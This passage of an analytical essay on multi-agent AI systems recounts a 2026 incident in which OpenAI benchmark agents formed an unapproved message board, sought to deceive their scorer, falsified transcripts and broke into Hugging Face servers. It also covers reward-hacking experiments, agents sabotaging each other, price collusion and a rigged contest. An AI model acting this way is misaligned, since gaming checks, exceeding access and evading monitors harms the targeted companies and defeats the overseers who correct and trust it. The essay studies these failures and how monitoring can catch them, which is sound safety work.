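Anthropic set the goal in both Fermat runs. The August agents largely divided up the work themselves through the graph, while the later team's lead had authority to assign it. Anthropic could have stopped either team by cutting off its access to the model. This would have been especially simple in the thousand-agent run, where every request to the model passed through one gateway.

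Few goals are as easy to specify or check as a computer-checked proof. A company can tell a team of agents to make its customers happier, but no program can confirm that each step makes them happier. Without such a check, agents have to judge each other's work, and the shared errors and bad compromises that affect other teams become harder to avoid.

The agents' goal was exact, but it covered only part of what mathematicians want. By Claude's own assessment, the August proof isn't readable as mathematics, proves several famous theorems only in restricted forms, and would fail most of Mathlib's automatic entry rules. After an update to Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. Buzzard's project, by contrast, promised additions to Mathlib and a document that would help people explore a modern proof. The agents had no test for readability or reuse comparable to the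 computer check of the proof, so they could finish a proof without achieving either.

Lean also doesn't check how the agents behave. An agent could misuse its access or coordinate with others in ways nobody had approved, and still submit a valid proof. Anthropic therefore isolated the agents from the internet and monitored their actions during the thousand-agent run.

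## The agents that organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI also tried to isolate the agents it was testing in July 2026, both from the internet and from each other. Nobody had set the agents up as a team, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises a longer technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on 7 to 13 July and on how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

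### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through one specified flaw. An agent that succeeds finds a secret code, which it submits as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing power to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

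Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of them have no solution that uses the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents were therefore nearly 50 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other.

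On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible noticed traces of other agents in internal software they all used. It left a message there asking for ideas. Others soon found the message, and within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became a shared message board.

The agents quickly worked out how to produce the secret code for any task without breaking into anything, and submitting it would have earned them a pass. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI's version did not check this. The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, which according to OpenAI did not raise their scores.

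The attack grew out of this search. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might be useful, and asked whether anyone had login details. The next day, another agent found some exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a first way into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Agents eventually ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

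Of 533 agents that had already used the board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part. But most of these agents were already looking for ways to cheat, and only a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched ever used the board, so the 90% is weak evidence of how a typical agent would have behaved.

Activity fell sharply early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. They included all eleven that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

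### How the agents divided the work

The board began as a peer network, and most of its traffic remained exchanges between peers. Wijk and colleagues used patterns in the text to sort about 75,000 messages and files by type. About half shared information or ideas, and a quarter asked questions or made requests. Only 5% coordinated work, for example by assigning a task or asking others to pause.

That 5% mattered more than its size suggests. About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived that happened to have the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over. The newcomer noticed that agents were duplicating each other's work and began assigning tasks. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5%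 by 11 July, when other agents were directing most of the attack.

Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that led back to this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%, but even 15% would be a lot of influence for an agent that nobody had appointed.

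Unlike the employer in Coase's theory, this coordinator couldn't pay other agents, dismiss them or cut their budgets, and they were free to ignore it. It had a plan, good notes and enough computing power to still be running the next day, which most agents on the board lacked. Prices played almost no part. The investigators found a few explicit swaps of help, but agents mostly gave away what they knew.

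The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim ownership of a job, post a "hold" to make others wait, or veto a proposal. In one case, a file that a team depended on disappeared and its owner stopped responding. A teammate had a copy, but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to add files to that location. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

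Other attempts at coordination went badly. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then took their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that a peer's automated messages were blocking its team's queue and that the peer had ignored requests to pause.

The agents built new tools to deal with some of the coordination overhead. When the list of messages became too long to read comfortably, at least two agents independently came up with personal mailboxes, and the second agent's version caught on. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began to sign their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, although at least one recipient seems to have acted on a signature without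 checking it.

The strangest role was recruiter. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent tried them, so the coordinator told a few long-running agents to find others with little computing budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent agreed and then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another reminded it of its promise and argued that its task was already lost, while the result could save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent reasoned that it didn't want to throw away its remaining budget but that fairness required it to go ahead. It appears to have done so, though the investigators aren't certain.

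### What one agent could not have done

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This is a judgement, because nobody ran a lone agent for comparison.

The dangerous experiments are the best argument that a collective can exceed its members. If an experiment ends the run of the agent that tries it but reveals something useful to the others, a lone agent could never use the result, even with 1,200 times the computing budget, because its only run would be over. A thousand isolated agents couldn't use it either, since those that learned something couldn't pass it on. When agents can communicate, only one has to try the experiment for the rest to learn from it. In one early case, an agent announced that it was about to try something risky, promised to report back, and was never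 heard from again. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

This is an advantage over the equal-budget baseline, of a kind the debating and mathematics teams didn't have. It depends on agents being willing to sacrifice their own tasks, which a designer might not want to encourage.

How much the group achieved overall is less clear. It never found a general way to deceive the scorer during the period the investigators studied, and they note that some of the coordination may have distracted agents from that aim. In the attack itself, individual agents made the main breakthroughs, and one of them found both the login details and the first way in. A single persistent agent might have got that far, but this one learned from the board what to look for, and hundreds of others joined through the board once it succeeded. In less than 13 hours, the agents went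 from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters.

Communication also spread a mistake. Most of the agents already had codes that would have passed, but newcomers repeatedly read on the board that those codes weren't enough. An agent that had never heard of the supposed check could have submitted its code and got full marks. The agents were trying to raise their test scores, and by that measure the group may well have done worse than its members would have with the code and no discussion.

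The evidence has unusual weaknesses. The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, although it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. The investigators warn that it may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately.

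The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI decided which questions were in scope and could remove non-public details from the report. Figures such as the coordinator's share of assignments are therefore rough. The attack itself is not in doubt, because Hugging Face and OpenAI each found traces of it and the stolen login details matched.

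### Group agency and the discursive dilemma

Hugging Face at first reported an attack by "an autonomous AI agent" without knowing whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. From the outside, hundreds of agents had looked like one. Philosophers have asked whether it makes sense to treat companies, courts and governments as single agents with goals of their own, and the same question applies to a group of AI agents like this one.

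Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that some groups really are agents. On their account, an agent has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, acts on both, and keeps them reasonably consistent. A company can do all this. Their main argument that a company's beliefs are more than shorthand for what most of its members think is the discursive dilemma.

In the standard example, which *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* retells, three judges decide whether a defendant broke a contract. Under the law, the defendant broke it if two premises are true: the contract forbade a certain act, and the defendant did it.

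| | Contract forbade the act? | Defendant did it? | Contract broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, contrasts two ways the court could decide. If the judges vote directly on the conclusion, the defendant wins, and the court can't give reasons that a majority supports. If they vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, the defendant loses, although two of the three judges think the contract was never broken.

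*Groups with Minds of Their Own*, also by Pettit, gives an example of the reverse problem. Three judges are deciding whether to order a retrial, which either of two faults in the original trial would justify. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Two of the three judges therefore want a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground for it.

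A cleverer voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved that if a rule accepts any consistent set of opinions, always gives an answer, counts members equally, and decides every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question, the group will sometimes contradict itself. To stay consistent, a group must therefore be ready to hold some views that most of its members reject. That is why List and Pettit think a group's mind can't be a simple summary of its members' minds.

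Critics answer that members can anticipate this. If the court votes on the premises, Judge B knows that the defendant will lose, which B thinks is wrong. B can make the defendant win by voting "no" on the first premise as well. The verdict then looks like the group's considered view, but it was decided by one judge's tactical vote.

### Did the agents have a goal as a group?

A similar dilemma could easily arise on a message board. Suppose agents post their findings one at a time, and come to treat it as settled that attacking a company would reveal how the scorer works and that learning this is worth almost any risk. Newcomers who rely on both claims would join the attack. But if the three agents whose opinions settled these claims had split the way the judges did, two of the three would have decided against attacking.

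There is little sign that this happened. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol identify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and nobody checked the classifications in detail.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
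| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment or take a share of the work | 25 |
| Reset the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Help peers or the collective | 21 |

Nearly all of the agents had a reason connected with their own task, and only a quarter were acting on an assignment or a division of labour. Most reached the conclusion themselves, rather than needing a group to reach one they would have rejected individually.

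This favours a simpler reading. Many agents had received impossible tasks, all of them expected the same scorer, and nearly all ran on the same model. Such agents would tend to want the same thing and think of similar ways to get it, much as people in a burning theatre all head for the exits without forming a group agent. The heavy concentration of unsolved tasks on the board is what this reading predicts.

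A shared incentive doesn't fully explain the agents' cooperation, though. Agents often helped when they had nothing to gain, and the investigators noticed no attempts to free-ride on others' work. Some agents set up experiments whose results would arrive only after their own runs had ended. OpenAI quotes one agent observing that it had drifted from its original task into work for the "swarm".

Training plausibly explains this extra cooperation. OpenAI had taught its models to work together through an official messaging tool, and believes some of them extended the habit to channels it had not approved. That would also explain why so many agents treated strangers on the board as colleagues. The sacrifices were often less selfless than they sound. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early, but only after deciding its own chances of success were close to zero. Another,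 which had first proposed one of the risky experiments, called off its own attempt minutes before submitting because it risked failing its task.

By List and Pettit's standards, the group had some features of an agent. The board stored shared beliefs, including the false one about the scorer. Hundreds of agents changed direction together when a better opportunity appeared, and projects continued after the agents that started them had stopped. But no procedure reconciled conflicting beliefs, teams undid each other's work, and agents could ignore holds. The group seems to have been much less unified than a company or a court.

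Individual agents also faced some pressure to go along with the rest. One recognised an action as unauthorised and paused, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it carried on as though it had received proper permission. Similarly, a single objection stopped an agent that had asked whether it might use a hacked system to email a dataset's owner and request access. In both cases, a reply on the board replaced the agent's own judgement, which is closer to what List and Pettit have in mind than the mass decision to attack.

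Running the same agents with a safe way to report that a task is impossible could test the simpler reading. If the board still formed and agents still gave up their own tasks for it, a shared incentive would not be enough to explain their behaviour. We can describe the group's aggregate goal without settling whether the group had a mind. The agents worked together on ways to deceive a scorer, and then on getting into Hugging Face, and neither aim appeared in anyone's instructions.

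### Who steered the agents, and why nobody stopped them

OpenAI's researchers set each agent's task and made clear in the instructions that only the specified flaw counted, but no person directed the group. The coordinator agents partly directed it, as did any other agent that posted a convincing request, and most participants decided for themselves what to work on.

OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, and it had several warnings. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the software they were using, OpenAI took that software offline and later rebuilt it,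 which erased the board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

Responders had treated the problem as a weakness in one piece of software. They closed the route the agents had exploited and removed the access they had gained. But OpenAI says that the leaders of the response didn't appreciate how significant the communication was. Erasing the messages couldn't remove what the internal model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model while the earlier board existed, and later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common over the course of one of the training runs that contributed to it.

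OpenAI's main tool for watching individual agents, a system that reads models' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is believable, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and many acknowledged that it was outside their task. But the estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

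The incident shows what monitoring single agents can miss, though not that such monitoring is useless. An agent that checks a stranger's program or answers a technical question may be doing nothing alarming on its own, even if its answer is one step in an attack. OpenAI makes a similar point about security flaws, which can look minor separately but combine into a route through a whole system. Monitoring therefore has to cover the messages between agents as well as each agent's work.

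Some agents refused to take part, and a few limited what they did on ethical grounds. But in all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Uneasy agents sometimes consulted the board instead. How cheating spreads between agents is hard to work out from a single incident, so researchers have since studied it in controlled experiments.

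OpenAI reacted on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and only because agents had moved on to attacking OpenAI's own systems. It stopped the tests, and by the next day it had connected the tests to the breach. By then, stopping the original agents was no longer enough, because agents running on a different internal model had used material the earlier ones left behind to regain administrator access. Responders also had to disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and remove 22 accounts that agents had created. Any central means of stopping agents would also have to deal with what they leave behind.

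## Cheating and collusion that spread between agents

Controlled experiments can test whether well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group. Economists already knew of one way a group can fail even if no member breaks a rule. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) considered people who produce something together when nobody can see each person's contribution.

Suppose ten agents share their output equally. An agent that works uses up 3 and adds 10 to the output, so if all ten work, each receives 10 and is left with 7. An agent that stops working saves 3 and loses only 1, its tenth of the missing 10. If every agent stops working for this reason, the output falls to zero.

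Unequal shares don't help. If one agent stops working, the output drops from 100 to 90. Nobody knows which agent stopped, so to deter all ten, each must lose at least 3 when the output is 90. Payments would have to fall by 30 in total, but the team has only 10 less to pay out. As long as the team pays out everything it makes, at least one agent gains by stopping.

The result is even stricter when agents can vary their effort by degrees. In Border's *Moral hazard in teams*, the agents' payments must add up to the output. An agent chooses the right amount of effort only if its pay rises by 1 whenever output rises by 1. With *n* agents, total pay would then rise by *n*, but only 1 more is available, so sharing the output fails even for two agents.

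An outside party that can keep the money solves the problem. If it pays each agent 10 when the output reaches 100 and nothing otherwise, an agent that stops working loses 10 to save 3. The outsider doesn't need to know who worked. Holmström suggests that this gives firms whose owners and workers are partly separate an advantage over partnerships. Without an outsider, a team may need drastic rules, such as the "massacre" contract in Rasmusen's *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (1987), which punishes all members but one after a poor result.

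To steer the group, somebody outside it should therefore be able to withhold its reward. But the outsider needs watching too, as Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) argue in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*. In the example, the outsider keeps all 90 if one agent stops working. It could secretly pay an agent 20 to stop, more than the 7 the agent would earn by working, and keep the remaining 70.

### A cheat that teammates can see

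The outsider must also measure the output correctly. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, cites managers at the bank Wells Fargo who sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. The equivalent for AI agents is reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on how cheating starts and spreads among agents. Vaid recorded the designs and predictions in advance. The experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, but about 16,000 of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating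 if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16 with a shared record of the programs teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether each was accepted. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The main cause was a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

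Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But Vaid didn't randomly assign which agents saw a cheat. Teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads others to cheat too. Experiments with planted records give better causal evidence, because Vaid chose what each agent saw. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated in one of these experiments.

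| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 9 | 17 |
| One | 96 | 86 | 58 |
| Three | 100 | 94 | 68 |

Seeing one cheat get accepted at least doubled the rate of cheating in all three models. Luna's rate rose by 52 percentage points, a large increase but well short of the 90-point gap between 94% and 4%.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested other models and other cheats and found nearly the opposite ranking of developers, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A model's record in one setting is evidently a poor guide to its behavior in another.

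### Rejection, warnings and networks

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had later reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised its author. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. That figure is hard to interpret, because in other experiments about a third of agents cheated with an empty record once they knew how acceptance worked.

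A visible cheat seems to show agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Permission matters because the same code spread more when the record showed it as accepted. But agents also copy the method without any sign of approval, since a working cheat with no author or label still raised cheating among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

The habit partly carried over to new tasks. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they hadn't. Vaid assigned the first problem's record, so this difference is causal too. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%), so replacing agents between tasks may be an easy precaution.

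Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 were always honest, and the other 191 decided for themselves whether to cheat. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

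Part of the gap between 44% and 2% could arise because neighbours cheat for the same reason, without copying each other. In that first round, about 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated, but only about six could see the planted cheat, so most of the early cheats must have started independently. Seeing honest programs fail may have prompted some of them. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated with an empty record. On the networks' other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Some cheating very likely passed between neighbours, given the results with planted records, but the network results don't show how much.

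Warnings worked well if they came early. When an honest agent posted in the team's chat that the test was faulty and named the rule, cheating fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18. But when the record already contained an accepted cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. In the networks, the cheating rate in the last round was 12% with warnings, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

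Every agent had written instructions not to cheat, but when the automatic check contradicted those instructions, most followed the check. Whoever controls the check therefore has more influence over such a team than whoever writes its rules. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Hu and colleagues found that code review reduced cheating, but reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

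### Agents that get in each other's way

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a wider range of experiments, mostly with its own Claude models. In the most successful one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. With Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

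The group found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but roughly half of those flaws were in parts of the projects that the independent agents had no instructions to search. In the parts that both searched, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable. A fair comparison would let the independent agents search wherever they liked with the same budget.

Building something together was harder. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. Appointing one agent as chief executive or prescribing roles made little difference. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but most never became part of the game, often because they conflicted with each other. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked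 on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted.

Agents also failed because they were too alike. In one early run, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name. This was harmless, but similar behaviour can overload a shared resource. When agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with up to 30 automatic requests a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. An agent that checks more often than its rivals may get its own job in sooner, but when they all do this, almost no jobs are accepted.

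Two further experiments tested what agents believe. In the first, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lying increased, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. In the second, groups of four had to choose between two options by combining facts that only individual members knew. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Stronger models are better at sharing evidence, but even the best groups did worse than a lone agent with all the facts, which was right nearly every time.

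In the sabotage experiment, three copies of a model had the incompatible jobs of rewriting the same program on the same machine, each in a different language. None knew about the others. Over four hours, agents of every model tested came to assume that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as somebody else's.

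How these conflicts ended depended on the model. In 120 runs per model, 98% of the conflicts with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end. In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in. But capable models didn't always show restraint, since the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace.

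### Sellers that keep prices high

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's public prices to the penny, which Anthropic also calls collusion. Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because competing sellers with equal costs also tend to charge the same. Judging whether the agents colluded also requires knowing how high the price was and what happened to any seller that undercut it.

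*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) showed that simple learning programs could keep prices high by punishing rivals that cut theirs. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) extended the question to language models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested newer models, but only the cheapest from each developer, with little or no reasoning. Four sellers, each with a cost of 1, set prices for 200 rounds. They couldn't communicate, and their instructions mentioned only profit. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximized their joint profit was 2.05. In the table, 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits.

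| Who ran the four firms | Extra monopoly profit captured, % | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini | 72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek | 24 | 1.51 |
| GPT | −15 | 2.62 |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2 | 1.41 |

The GPT firms charged so much that they lost customers and earned less than they would have by competing, while buyers were worse off than under a monopoly. Every mixed market had a lower average price than the average across the matching single-model markets, though sometimes only slightly. But mixing models didn't reliably reduce sellers' profits, which can rise when prices fall from above 2.05. Profits may even have risen in pairings with Gemini, which always opened at 3.00, but no effect of mixing on profits remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

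Economists usually use the word "collusion" only for high prices that sellers enforce. In Lee's market, a seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others kept theirs unchanged would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, so a cartel would need to punish it. Yet after the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about a fifth of the time.

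In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested directly whether AI sellers punish a rival for cutting its price. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared how the other seller behaved in both markets. Of nine models that set prices without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Changing the currency unit tenfold shifted six of seven results relative to the competitive and monopoly prices, which suggests that many agents were following fixed rules about numbers rather than defending a cartel.

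High prices hurt buyers equally whether sellers set them by mistake or by design. But the remedy depends on the cause, because a new competitor can undercut sellers that don't retaliate. Training could teach models to punish price cuts. When Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that kept undercutting it, the model learned to match the cuts. In four of nine runs, two copies of the trained model then kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable.

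Agents can also break their agreements. In a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to rival vending businesses and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

Reading the agents' reasoning doesn't reliably reveal collusion. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared what nine models wrote with how they set prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its pricing still charged more than the competitive price. Telling agents not to collude may work better. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), this instruction brought prices down almost to cost. But Lee cites an experiment in a different kind of market where a prohibition in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. Sellers' owners also have little reason to add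 such an instruction, since they profit from high prices.

### Organisations compared with single agents

Shen and colleagues found that groups of agents with one owner and a shared task behaved worse than single agents, though such groups should be easier to control than rival sellers. Single agents refused harmful jobs more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap on the consultancy tasks. When an agent in a group objected, the others sometimes left it out of later emails and finished the proposal without it. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from groups also scored groups lower than single agents, at 0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

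A newer model changed the results considerably. The table shows how much higher or lower groups scored than single agents, on scales of the same length.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Conduct, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Conduct, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Recommending news | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Treating sepsis on a budget | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

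With Opus 4.5, the conduct gap and the groups' business advantage both nearly disappeared on two tasks. On those tasks, much of the advantage that groups of older models had may have come from doing things a single agent wouldn't. On the news task, groups still won more views by recommending more misinformation. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap, and one of them scored poorly on conduct whether it worked alone or in a group.

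### From members' goals to the group's goal

A group can even settle on a position that its members would not choose by themselves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, had agents repeatedly choose between two opinions, A and B, after seeing what everyone else had chosen. The chance of choosing A closely followed

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))],

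where *m* runs from −1 if everyone holds B to 1 if everyone holds A, *β* measures conformity and *h* measures the agent's own leaning towards A. With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 60% of the time. If 95% of the group holds B, it chooses A only 4% of the time, so the group stays with B although every member leans towards A.

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of about 100 pairs of opinions allowed such a trap. The group fell into it only under certain conditions, such as a large starting majority or a crowd of stubborn agents. From an even split, it usually reached the opinion its members preferred. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can also create biases that the individual models lack, depending on group size.

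These studies don't show that perfectly aligned agents would form a bad group. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that none of the experiments it reviews established that the members were perfectly aligned beforehand. Vaid's tests didn't establish this either, and the agents in them broke a rule they had all received. More dependable models could prevent much of that rule-breaking, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in those tests.

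Obedience wouldn't solve the other problems, because Holmström's workers, the agents flooding the queue and the sellers with high prices can all pursue exactly the goals they have and still produce a result nobody specified. Giving every member the group's whole goal would remove the conflict of interest only if each member could tell how its part affects the whole, and agents with narrow jobs often lost sight of that in the consultancy. So specifying each member's goal doesn't, in general, specify the group's goal. Somebody also has to decide what the group should achieve, judge its combined output, and set rules for when members' goals conflict.

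If nobody decides which agent's work should go ahead, the agents may decide for themselves. In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the three agents rewriting the same program agreed to a contest for the fastest version. The agent using Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the jobs their users had given them.

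## The proposal to govern agents through designed markets

If setting each agent's goal doesn't determine what the group will do, somebody has to write rules for the group. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by designing the market in which agents deal with each other. All five authors work at Google DeepMind, including Krier, who imagined delivery trucks' agents paying residents for clean air.

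### The patchwork hypothesis

Most AI safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will arrive as one system, which its developer can test before release. The patchwork hypothesis is that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general. In the paper's example, a group of agents produces a report that none of them could have produced alone. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse them, and an orchestrator writes the report.

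A single agent with all three tools could also write that report, so the example is weaker than the hypothesis. Single agents have also improved. Tomašev and colleagues cited a limit of under three hours on the software tasks most models could finish, but models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day. A single general agent could therefore emerge before a general collective does. The economic argument is stronger because the most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper specialists and software that routes work among them.

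The danger is that such a network could become generally capable without anyone noticing. Developers test their own models, not everyone's models together, and a better orchestrator could suddenly make existing agents more capable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks in many fields that no member can solve alone. This applies the best-member baseline to a whole economy. A group could beat that baseline just by using more computing, but that wouldn't matter here because its abilities could be just as dangerous.

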